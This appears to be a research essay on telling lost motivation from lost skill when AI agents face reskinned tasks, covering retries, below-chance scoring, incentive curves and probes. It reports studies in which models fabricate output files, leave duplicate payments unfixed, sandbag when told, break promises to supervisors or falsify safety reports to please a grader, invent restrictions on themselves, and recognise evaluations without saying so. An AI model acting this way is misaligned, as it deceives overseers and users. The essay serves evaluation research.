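Language models sometimes repeat an action because they are stuck in a loop. Everitt and colleagues saw this, especially in weaker models, when they counted how often models measured a block. They reported medians for that test, so that a few very long loops wouldn't make a model look dedicated.

The way an error reaches the agent can also change the number of retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes coding agents that needed data they had no permission to read. With ordinary error delivery, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, though no request could have succeeded. When a software layer delivered the error differently, both models made a single request and reported the problem every time. The difference is large, though each model had only six tasks per condition. An evaluator who took retries as a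 sign of determination would have drawn opposite conclusions about the same models on the same tasks, depending on how the error was delivered.

Counting only attempts that differ from earlier ones excludes simple loops but not learned retry routines. A model may have learned in training to try another tool after any error, whatever the tool is for. James discussed a similar puzzle in frogs. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot and, if that foot is missing, will often use the left. A built-in series of responses could produce this behavior, though some physiologists saw purpose in it.

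A retry routine should depend more on the error message than on the outcome. In Harbor, the evaluator could remove the buoy, tell the agent, and then block the northern channel. An agent that still tries the southern channel is probably following a routine, unless it wants something else there.

### Giving up when success seems impossible

An agent that weighs costs and benefits will try again if

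*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, *V* is how much it values the outcome and *C* is the cost of another attempt. Suppose that an attempt costs the equivalent of 2 points. An agent that values the buoy at 10 points will try again if it thinks its chance is above 20%, while one that values it at 2.5 needs a chance above 80%. If an agent quits, either its *p* or its *V* may be too low.

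The evaluator can raise *p* by truthfully telling the agent that the southern channel is open and that most boats get through. If the agent then sets off, pessimism explains its earlier inaction better than indifference does. As with the hint about Orchard, a control group should get encouragement without the information.

Published accounts sometimes call pessimism a lack of motivation. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that abandons an idea after one negative result, sometimes starting to write up its work without announcing that it is stopping. The paper attributes this to a lack of intrinsic drive, but also says the system doesn't know how often first experiments fail because of a bug. That sounds more like a wrong estimate of *p*. The account is also anecdotal and doesn't compare systems with and without this information.

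An agent can even stop because of an obstacle it has invented. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six AI systems as long-term personal assistants. Reviewers attributed 18.9% of the 2,096 failures to restrictions the assistants had imposed on themselves. In one case, a Qwen model guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to retry after "a companion entry" arrived. On day 24, it reported that it hadn't retried because no such entry had come. Its inaction could look like indifference, but the note suggests that it was waiting for something it wrongly believed it needed.

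The same benchmark includes cases that are harder to interpret. Some assistants used up their allowance for inspecting records directly and left a problem unresolved, although they could still have found the missing facts by comparing records, as they had done before. This fits the prediction for lost motivation, but the assistants may not have thought of comparing records. A reminder that mentions the method without urging them to use it could help distinguish between these two explanations.

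The ways an agent can stop or ask for help may also affect whether it gives up. *Drift-Bench* (2026) compares two runs in which a search returned no results. In one, the agent moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. In the other, it could also ask the user for clarification, but it gave up immediately without asking. The paper suggests that having this option made the agent more willing to stop. One pair of runs can't establish that, but it is a good reason to offer the same ways of stopping or asking for help in Orchard and Harbor.

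### Recovering toward a different goal

Flexible recovery shows that an agent is pursuing some outcome, but not necessarily the intended one. In the invented Harbor results, agent D finds new routes almost as often as agent A, but its routes lead to the lamp.

The coding agents without permission to read their data may be a real example of agents whose goal is to appear finished. In half of the runs where errors were delivered in the ordinary way, Qwen3-32B worked around the obstacle by producing a result file with contents it must have made up. A learned habit of always delivering a file would explain this equally well.

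An agent can also pass a task's own test without fixing an earlier mistake. Dokme and colleagues found this in 40 of the 84 passing runs in a set of simulated phone apps, and some of the uncorrected mistakes were duplicate payments. As with the yellow gem and the red line, whether those agents recovered depends on whether the designer intended them to finish the task or repair the damage.

### Scores below chance

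An agent that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should score about as well as it would by guessing. Suppose the Harbor agent sees 100 pairs of pictures and has to choose the finished game in each. If it guessed, it would get 30 or fewer right only about once in 25,000 tests. A score that low means its choices contain information about the right answers. Clinicians use the same reasoning to detect faked memory loss.

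The agent may still be trying its best. If it has mistaken the buoy for a hazard, it will reliably choose the wrong picture without meaning to. A comprehension check on the buoy's role can reveal this mistake.

The absence of below-chance scores is only weak evidence against deliberate underperformance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing would give 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. All 12 scores were above chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

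Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored lower, but only because it chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the other two models fell far below chance in most subjects, with scores as low as 2.4%. They could therefore avoid right answers, but mostly hadn't done so when told to underperform.

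An agent that has merely lost interest has even less reason to avoid right answers, and may pick whichever option is easiest. The evaluator should therefore also compare how often the agent chooses each answer position in Orchard and in Harbor. A strong new preference for one position suggests that the agent has stopped using the content of the questions, but confusion could cause this as easily as indifference.

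## Testing whether the agent still wants the outcome

An evaluator could tell the failing Harbor agent, "This is Orchard with new pictures, and the grey buoy is the golden apple." If the agent then starts winning, the sentence may have helped it recognize the buoy as the outcome. But the sentence also contains the cues "Orchard", "golden" and "apple", and the agent may need one of them before it will pursue anything. To find out which explanation is right, the evaluator has to restore the information and the cue separately.

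### Crossing the key with the cue

The information comes from a mapping key, which for this test should describe the old elements only by their roles ("the buoy is the outcome, worth 10 points") and leave out Orchard's names and colors. The suspected motive cue is gold paint on the buoy. The evaluator runs four versions of Harbor on the same layouts: one with neither addition, one with the key, one with the paint and one with both. These are invented success rates for three agents that each win 85% of their Orchard games:

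| Version of Harbor | Recognition failure | Cue-dependent motivation | Competence failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Key only | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| Cue only | 20% | 85% | 20% |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 20% |

The first agent needed to know what the objects were, and gold paint alone didn't help it. The second agent gained nothing from the key but won as soon as the buoy was gold. The third agent did equally badly in every version, as we would expect if it can't carry out the task in this skin.

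A row of 20s can also come from a bad test. The agent may not have understood the key, or its motive cue may be the trees rather than the gold. Repeating the comprehension checks with the key in place would reveal the first problem. To check for the second, the evaluator can go back to Orchard, paint the apple grey and tell the agent that it is still the outcome. If the agent keeps winning, it probably didn't need the gold. The subtasks from the skill test should also confirm that the third agent lacks the skill.

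Real agents will often produce less tidy results:

| Neither | Key only | Cue only | Both | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 85% | The agent has lost both recognition and motivation |
| 20% | 85% | 85% | 85% | The cue also identifies the outcome, or the key also motivates |
| 21% | 43% | 43% | 85% | The agent lacks recognition in half of the games and motivation in half, independently |
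| 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | The agent has lost recognition and some of its skill |

The third row follows from multiplying the chances. With neither addition, the agent wins 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 21% of its games. Each addition removes one factor of 0.5, so with both the agent wins 85%. An evaluator who added the two gains of 22 points would expect only 65%, and might wrongly conclude that the key and the cue strengthen each other.

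Distinguishing these patterns takes more games than the first table suggests. With 100 games per version, a rise from 20% to 85% is easy to detect, but the estimate of how much the cue changes the key's benefit has a margin of error of about 15 points.

### Checking that the cue carries no task information

Gold paint could itself be a hint. An agent that remembers Orchard might reason that the gold thing was the prize last time and is probably the prize now. It would then win with the cue alone because the paint restored its recognition.

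To detect this, the evaluator can run the picture test from the recognition checks twice, first with a grey buoy and then with a gold one. If the agent chooses correctly more often when the buoy is gold, it is getting information from the paint. Gold is also easier to see against a grey sea, so the evaluator should also run the test with an equally bright purple buoy. As a further check, the evaluator can test a new agent that has never played Orchard, which should do no better with gold than with purple.

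In an even more direct test, the evaluator puts the cue on the wrong object. The key lists the buoy at 10 points and the lamp at zero, but the lamp is painted gold. An agent that used gold only to identify the prize should head for the buoy, because the key is better information, while one that pursues gold for its own sake should still head for the lamp. The evaluator should also ask a copy of the agent which object earns points, because an agent that ignored the key would also go to the lamp.

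### What a choice between features shows

A choice test puts two features that used to go together on separate objects. Langosco and colleagues offered an agent trained to seek a yellow line a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They placed the objects at random, so the agent couldn't rely on position as the CoinRun agent did. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which puts the underlying rate at roughly 82% to 94%, so color clearly guided its choices more than shape did.

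However, the agent could go for the gem either because it values yellow things or because it wants whatever it was trained to reach and uses yellow to identify it. Langosco and colleagues call this problem "observation ambiguity".

The lamp test could separate the two if the agent could understand a key. But this agent's network receives only images of the maze. It also has no memory of earlier moves, so it couldn't learn within an episode that the gem earns nothing. More training could teach it that, but would also change the agent under test. An agent this simple may behave the same whether it values a color or only uses the color to identify the target.

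The preference for color doesn't hold for every agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various colors and shapes, then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects. The agents tended to choose by shape more than by color, and they favored crosses most. An evaluator therefore has to test which feature matters to a particular agent.

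Their method also records how often an agent reaches neither object within 200 moves. On a reskinned task, a test that counted only completed choices could fail to distinguish an agent that chooses the wrong object 80% of the time from one that chooses it 10% of the time and otherwise wanders.

Brown and Young then checked whether the choices formed a consistent ranking. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

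P(A chosen over B) = logistic(score of A − score of B).

Under this formula, an agent that prefers a cross to a ring by three to one, and the ring to a diamond by three to one, should prefer the cross to the diamond by nine to one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents' choices were largely consistent, although their training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. But a consistent ranking doesn't show that an agent values the features, because ranking objects by their resemblance to a remembered target would also be consistent.

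Some of the agents had trained on one goal and then another, and features of the first goal still attracted them after the second stage. A Harbor agent that circles the gold lamp may therefore be pursuing something it learned to want before it played Orchard. Testing a copy saved before the Orchard training would help show whether it is.

### Raising and lowering the incentive

If an agent has the skill but doesn't care enough to use it, a stronger incentive should improve its performance. Researchers applied this reasoning when they paid people more to finish the tedious re-rendered key-and-door game.

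Everitt and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to build the tallest two-block tower and varied the encouragement in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a task. In one version they told it to "really go for it", and in another they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first raised performance, though still well short of the model's full skill, and the second lowered it, especially when the model had five blocks to choose from.

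The decline after discouragement is useful evidence because the blocks, actions and scoring hadn't changed. It suggests that a few discouraging words can produce worse towers without removing any skill. The small benefit of encouragement is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken "really go for it" as advice to measure more carefully. In that case, the prompt supplied some strategy as well as motivation. Both results also come from one model on one task.

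For a reskin, the evaluator should use both prompts in both skins. Suppose that encouragement raises the Harbor score from 20% to 80% but leaves Orchard at 85%. The Orchard agent may already have been close to its limit, so this result wouldn't show that only the Harbor agent lacked motivation. Harder Orchard levels, where the agent wins about half of its games, would make the comparison fairer.

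### Curves that move sideways or lose height

Testing a range of incentives can reveal more than testing two. Researchers who study brain stimulation have done this for decades. A rat will press a lever to receive electrical pulses in a brain pathway called the medial forebrain bundle. As the pulse frequency increases, the rat presses faster, along an S-shaped curve from almost nothing to a maximum.

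A single point on this curve can be misleading. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit of Rewards?* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a drug that greatly increases pressing at 40 pulses per second, has much less effect at 70 and has none at 100, where the rat is already pressing as fast as it can. An evaluator who offered the Harbor agent only a very large reward could miss a loss of motivation for the same reason.

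The curve-shift method instead measures the whole curve of pressing rate against stimulation strength, before and after a change. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) explains the traditional interpretation. If the curve moves sideways, the rat needs stronger or weaker stimulation to work equally hard, so the reward's effectiveness has changed. If the top of the curve drops, the rat can't press as fast as before, so its physical capacity has changed. In one experiment the paper describes, amphetamine moved the curve to the left, pimozide (which blocks dopamine receptors) moved it to the right, and the two effects canceled when the rats received both drugs.

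The same idea seems to suit Harbor well. The evaluator would vary the reward for reaching the buoy from 1 to 1,000 points and plot how often the agent reaches it at each value. A curve shifted to the right would suggest weaker motivation, and a lower ceiling would suggest lost skill.

The interpretation isn't reliable. Adding weight to the lever both lowers the curve and moves it sideways, though the stimulation is as rewarding as ever. The reason follows from the rule for retrying after a setback, *p* × *V* > *C*. Suppose that the effort of an attempt offsets 2 points of reward and the agent has an even chance of success, so it needs a reward of more than 4 points. It needs more than 8 if the effort doubles, if its estimated chance of success halves, or if each point comes to matter half as much. All three changes move the curve by the same amount.

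*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* raises the same objection to progressive-ratio tests, which vary the number of responses needed for each reward. Counting how many noisy measurements a model takes before it stops has a similar weakness, because a model that stops early may be indifferent or may need unusual effort to measure.

### Varying reward and cost together

Shizgal and his colleagues dealt with part of the problem by varying both the strength of a rewarding burst of stimulation and how long rats had to hold down a lever to earn it. Hernandez and colleagues used this method to reexamine cocaine, which many researchers thought made the brain's reward system more sensitive. They found that its main effect was to make rats willing to hold the lever two to four times as long for the same stimulation. Cocaine could have done this by making the reward larger or the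 effort less unpleasant, but not by making the reward system more sensitive.

To illustrate the method, suppose that in an invented version of Harbor an agent will use at most 20*n*/(*n* + 10) moves to earn *n* points. The value of points levels off, so the agent will never use more than 20 moves, whatever the reward.

| Points offered | Original agent | Each point counts half as much | Each move feels twice as costly |
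|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 moves | 6.7 moves | 5 moves |
| 90 | 18 moves | 16.4 moves | 9 moves |
| 990 | 19.8 moves | 19.6 moves | 9.9 moves |

With a reward of 10 points, both changes make the agent noticeably less willing to work. With 990 points, the agent that has become less sensitive to points is almost back to normal, but the agent that has become more averse to making moves is still willing to make only half as many as normal.

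The method works here only because the value of points levels off. If *n* points were always worth *n* moves, halving the value of a point and doubling the cost of a move would have the same effect at every reward size. Pallikaras and Shizgal suspect that small cash payments to people have this problem, and suggest paying in chocolate that participants must eat before leaving. Points announced in a prompt may have the same problem.

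Even when the value does level off, an agent that values every reward half as much, however large, produces the same numbers as the agent that finds moves twice as effortful. More attractive alternatives, such as circling the lamp, can have a similar effect. Pallikaras and Shizgal acknowledge that their method can't separate these causes. This is a serious limitation for a reskin, because the evaluator most wants to know whether the agent cares less about the outcome or finds the new version harder.

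Measuring effort separately can help. If the agent uses as many moves and as much reasoning on the Harbor subtasks as on the matching Orchard ones, greater effort is a less likely explanation. The agent must also be able to register the incentive. Announcing a bigger reward would not affect the CoinRun agent, because it sees only the game.

### Changing beliefs about what earns reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed an incentive without changing the task or its prompt. They wanted to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. They mainly tested checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training.

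The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

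Both copies then did the same programming job. Finishing it required a restricted file-editing tool, and a model could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise to finish the job, with about 300 runs for each figure:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
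|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could evidently finish the job by breaking its promise, and whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which gave models an incentive to falsify a safety report.

Each set of documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. In preliminary experiments where the documents gave only one party's preference, models sometimes assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Without an opposing preference, the model's obedience to the leadership would have looked like obedience to European law.

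Besides changing the intended belief, both versions of the documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

### Less motivated, or less convinced?

The early checkpoint may have cared less about the grader, or it may have absorbed the new belief less well. In the second case, the manipulation would have failed, and the small difference would not be a sign of weaker motivation.

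Højmark and colleagues ran several controls, using harmless coding preferences such as single or double quotation marks. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, so even the early one had learned it. The researchers also gave users, leadership and European law conflicting preferences. Across checkpoints, the models' responses to conflicts involving the grader grew much more than their responses to the other conflicts. If later checkpoints were only better at absorbing documents, they should have become more responsive to all of these parties.

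A model can know something without thinking of it while working. The late checkpoint mentioned the learned preferences more often than the early one. On ten of the tasks, in the fifth of runs with the longest reasoning, the rates were about 11% and 1%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The late checkpoint still favored the grader more, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each of the three comparisons with another party. The trend also held among runs with reasoning of similar length.

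The filtered comparison is weaker than it looks from that percentage, because on those ten tasks the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and on several it kept none. The few runs that remained may not be typical.

The researchers ran these controls on coding style, not on broken promises. Together, the controls make it likely that the early checkpoint was less motivated by the grader, but part of the gap between 16 and 78 points could still come from the checkpoint not thinking of the grader when it made its choice. A more direct control would pause each promise-breaking run just before the choice and ask a copy of the model what the grader rewards. The evaluator could then compare only the runs in which the copy answered correctly.

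Even that check could mislead, because motivation can affect how a model answers questions about what it knows. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated European law's preference only 27% of the time. In a third of 312 answers from a repeat of the test, it confused the two preferences. In another 18%, it recalled both correctly but gave the leadership's preference to please the leadership. When the researchers trained the same starting model on the European documents alone, its recall was 100%. An evaluator who gets a low score on a comprehension check should read the wrong answers before concluding that the agent doesn't understand.

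### When the agent suspects a test

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes much less work than using documents, but they didn't see the increase from the early to the late checkpoint that they had found with the documents. They think one reason is that an explicit conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. In another, a model treated the stated preference as a trap.

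A reskin can cause the same problem by accident. A tidy puzzle with made-up names may look like a benchmark, but the same puzzle may look like real work when it is written as a harbor operator's request. If an agent tries harder or behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, that suspicion is a motive cue that the reskin may have added or removed.

Transcripts don't reliably show whether an agent has recognized that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who searched the agent's written reasoning for the word "test" would miss most cases of recognition. It is better to ask a separate copy of the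 agent whether each version of the task looks like a test, though the question may prompt suspicion.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment around it. The first kind may be unavoidable if a task is unusual or its stakes are very high, but it would also arise if the same task came up in real use. The second kind is specific to the test setup. Orchard and Harbor should therefore run in the same software, with the same tools and message formats, so that any difference in suspicion comes from the skin.

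The evaluator can also vary the agent's suspicion that it is being tested. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes how to make test-like prompts resemble ordinary requests while keeping their meaning. A language model writes seven versions of each prompt. A probe, which is a small model that reads another model's internal activations, then picks the version that looks most like real use. Real requests tend to be shorter and less neatly formatted than test prompts, so making a prompt resemble one could also make the task harder to follow. Each rewritten prompt therefore needs its own comprehension check.

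Suppose an agent wins 85% of its games when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If Orchard reads like a test and Harbor reads like real work, the agent will win 85% of its Orchard games and 50% of its Harbor games, and the reskin will seem to have damaged its skill. Writing each game in both styles would reveal the mistake, because the agent would win 85% of the test-like games and 50% of the ordinary ones in both Orchard and Harbor.

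## Probing internal representations of the task and the goal

Some agents can't answer questions about a reskinned task, and others answer wrongly although they have the information. A probe may help if the evaluator has access to the agent's network. Each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers called activations, and the evaluator can train a probe to detect one specific fact from them, such as which square the buoy is on.

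### Training a probe

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find out whether an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error was planning ahead. For each square of the 8-by-8 grid, one probe had to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, or that it never would. Another had to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. An evaluator can follow the same steps:

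1. Run the agent for many episodes and save its activations at every step. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 episodes.
2. Label each step with the correct answer. The game supplies the positions of objects, and the agent's later moves supply the labels for its plans.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score, *w*ₖ · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score.
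4. Test the probe on levels that it hasn't seen.
5. Train a comparison probe on the raw game board. If it does equally well, the first probe may be working out the answer by itself.

The Sokoban probes had only 160 weights each, so they could compute little on their own, and they did far better than probes that received the board. The answer for most squares was "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have looked accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each possible answer separately and averaged the scores.

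In Harbor, the evaluator should train separate probes for different facts, because the three explanations make different predictions about which facts survive the reskin.

| What the probe reads | Recognition failure | Competence failure | Motivational cue-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task this is | May be missing | Present | Present |
| Where the objects are | Usually present | Present | Present |
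| Which object is the outcome | Missing or wrong, if this is what the agent doesn't recognize | Present | Present |
| Expected reward | May not rise near the buoy | Rises near the buoy, but perhaps less than in Orchard | May still rise near the buoy |
| Planned moves | Lead to the wrong place, or nowhere | Lead toward the buoy by a poor route | Lead somewhere else, or nowhere |

The first row is the least important, since an agent can play Harbor well without connecting it to Orchard. The last row can't distinguish a loss of recognition from a loss of motivation, because the plan may lead to the lamp in both cases. The evaluator needs the probe for the outcome to tell them apart.

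### Moving a probe from one skin to another

One test is to train a probe in Orchard and use it in Harbor. If the probe still works, the agent represents the probed fact in the same way in both games. If it fails, the agent may have lost the information or may now encode it differently. Training a second probe in Harbor helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

The evaluator also needs a control task, an idea that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Suppose that the real question is whether the outcome is to the left or right of the agent, so that guessing gives 50%. For the control task, each square the boat can occupy gets a random label, "left" or "right", which stays the same in every level. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. These are invented results:

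| Orchard probe in Orchard | Orchard probe in Harbor | Harbor probe in Harbor | Control task in Harbor | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 95% | 54% | Both skins share a code |
| 95% | 52% | 94% | 55% | The information survives in a different code |
| 95% | 51% | 53% | 52% | This kind of probe can't find the information |
| 95% | 52% | 94% | 92% | The probe can memorize almost anything, so its success means little |

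A small change in how the agent encodes information can make a probe fail. Suppose that one activation in Orchard is 1 when the apple is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The probe learns to predict "right" whenever the activation is above 0. In Harbor, the sea adds 3 to this activation in every state, so it is now 4 or 2. The probe always predicts "right" and scores 50%, although the agent distinguishes the two cases as clearly as before. If the evaluator subtracts each game's average from its activations, the values return to 1 and −1 and the probe works again.

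Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* that the timing of the test also matters. They gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B Blocksworld puzzles with more than a dozen sets of misleading names, in which "pick up" might become "attack". The model solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and 35% with one of the new sets. They averaged the model's activations for each action's name and compared these averages across the sets, rather than training probes.

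At first, the model represented the same action quite differently under different names. The representations became more similar as the model reasoned, and their similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. A probe trained on one skin could therefore fail on another at the start of an episode and succeed later, so the evaluator should test it at several points.

The shared codes also seem to help the model solve puzzles. Accuracy rose when the researchers averaged the codes over all the sets of names and blended the result into an early part of the model's reasoning. The gain reached 10 percentage points in some cases but was much smaller on average. In the deeper layers, the shared codes helped more than codes from a single set of names, which helped more than random numbers. The averages included the names under test, so leaving those out would test transfer more strictly.

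A probe trained only in Harbor may also detect just the buoy and still appear to have found a representation of the outcome, because the buoy is always the outcome there. The evaluator can avoid this by making levels in which the legend gives the 10 points to the buoy in half of the levels and to the lamp in the other half. A probe that responds only to the look of the buoy will then be wrong in half of them.

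### A language model in grid worlds

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, and from open floors to mazes without loops. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

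The researchers then changed the grids in four ways that preserved their difficulty: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, and swapping the start with the goal. For each change, they compared 300 pairs of grids and found no significant difference in success or in the accuracy of individual moves. The model evidently didn't depend on a familiar orientation. But the symbols and wording stayed the same, so this doesn't show how it would handle a new skin.

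One familiar object, a key, did influence the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

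Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the key acts as a motive cue. However, the prompt still explained that keys open doors, so the model may have been applying an instruction where it wasn't needed. Calling the key a "pebble" and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged would help separate these explanations. It would also be useful to know how often the model takes the same route when the key isn't there.

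The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations from just before it began to reason, to test what the model had encoded about each grid. Given a square's coordinates, the probe classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. An evaluator who had tried only the linear probe could have concluded that the model encoded little about the grid.

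The decoded maps often showed the agent or the goal on several neighboring squares, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. After the model reasoned, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't infer later moves from earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for guessing. For longer plans, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, though the probe still got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because routes often repeat the same move. Larger probes did no better overall, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply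 solving the maze.

Reasoning seems to make the model's next move easier to decode with a probe, but the map harder to decode. An evaluator who probed only after the model had reasoned might conclude that it had lost track of the goal, when it had already used that information to choose a move.

### Wrong moves that fit a wrong map

A move can be wrong on the true grid but right on the map decoded from the agent's activations. Such a move suggests that the agent is pursuing the goal but has mistaken where something is. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map, averaged over the five grid sizes. The last column multiplies the two before it:

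| Grid size | Suboptimal moves | Share of these that fit the decoded map | As a share of all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 2.7% | 48.3% | 1.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 4.8% | 42.4% | 2.0% |
| 11 × 11 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 11.8% |
| 13 × 13 | 20.6% | 64.5% | 13.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 21.3% | 60.1% | 12.8% |

On 11-by-11 grids, mistakes about the map could account for up to 11.8 of the 15.9 percentage points of error. But some wrong moves would fit any map by chance, because several moves are often equally good. If the goal is above and to the right of the agent on an open floor, both "up" and "right" are optimal.

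A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. An 11-by-11 grid with outer walls has a 9-by-9 interior. If the interior is open and the agent and goal are on random squares, any given move is optimal 45% of the time. In a maze without loops, one of the four moves is optimal, so the figure is 25%. At these rates, a scrambled map would fit 4.0 to 7.2 points' worth of wrong moves, leaving 4.6 to 7.8 of the original 11.8 points.

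The results by wall density also suggest that some of the matches between moves and the decoded map are due to luck. The share of suboptimal moves that fit the map fell from 88.4% on the most open grids where the model made mistakes to 37.4% in the densest mazes. Luck alone would produce a decline too, and 37.4% isn't far above 25%.

The appendix doesn't give a chance baseline, but it does report the reverse comparison. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. On small grids, most of the apparent disagreements between the model and its map therefore probably came from probe errors. Overall, the true grid fitted the model's moves slightly better (86.9% on average) than the decoded maps did (82.5%).

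The researchers got a better fit when they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. But if a move counts as correct when it suits any candidate, adding candidates can't lower the score and may raise it by chance, so this result needs a chance baseline too.

The best baseline would keep the size of the map's errors and randomize their direction. If the decoded map puts the goal two squares east of its true position, the scrambled map could put it two squares north instead. If the model's wrong moves fit the real decoded maps much more often than the scrambled ones, its mistakes probably follow from what it has misread.

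### What the CoinRun agent's value estimate shows

The agent that ran past the coin has two outputs, both built on the same image-processing layers. The policy, or actor, chooses the moves, and the value estimate, or critic, predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

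The two outputs, the policy and the value estimate, also disagreed with each other in the test with the permeable wall. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent trying to stay where it expected the most reward would have stopped there or come back, but this one always ran on through the wall, as if the goal were to move right.

This can happen because the value estimate helps to train the policy but doesn't choose the moves. In its simplest form, the training signal for a move is

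δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*) are the value estimates before and after the move, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A positive δ means that the move turned out better than expected, so training makes it more likely. After training, the policy acts without consulting *V*. In the training levels, moving right always led toward the wall and the coin, so nothing penalized a policy that had learned only to move right.

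*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two outputs may also rely on different features, even in a shared network, because the policy is used to choose actions and the value estimate to predict rewards. For example, the distance to the wall helps predict when the reward will come, but the policy may need only information about whether the way to the right is clear. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the policy and value estimate do specialize in different information when each has its own network.

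Like the test with the invisible coin, these results don't show whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it but gave it no weight. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall most, but occasionally the coin too, so the network may have detected it to some extent.

Probing the shared layers for the coin's position would be more direct. The evaluator would have to compare the result with a probe of an untrained network, because information about the coin's pixels passes through the early layers whether or not later layers use it. If the coin were much easier to find in the last shared layer of the trained network than in that of the untrained one, a failure to perceive the coin would be a less likely explanation.

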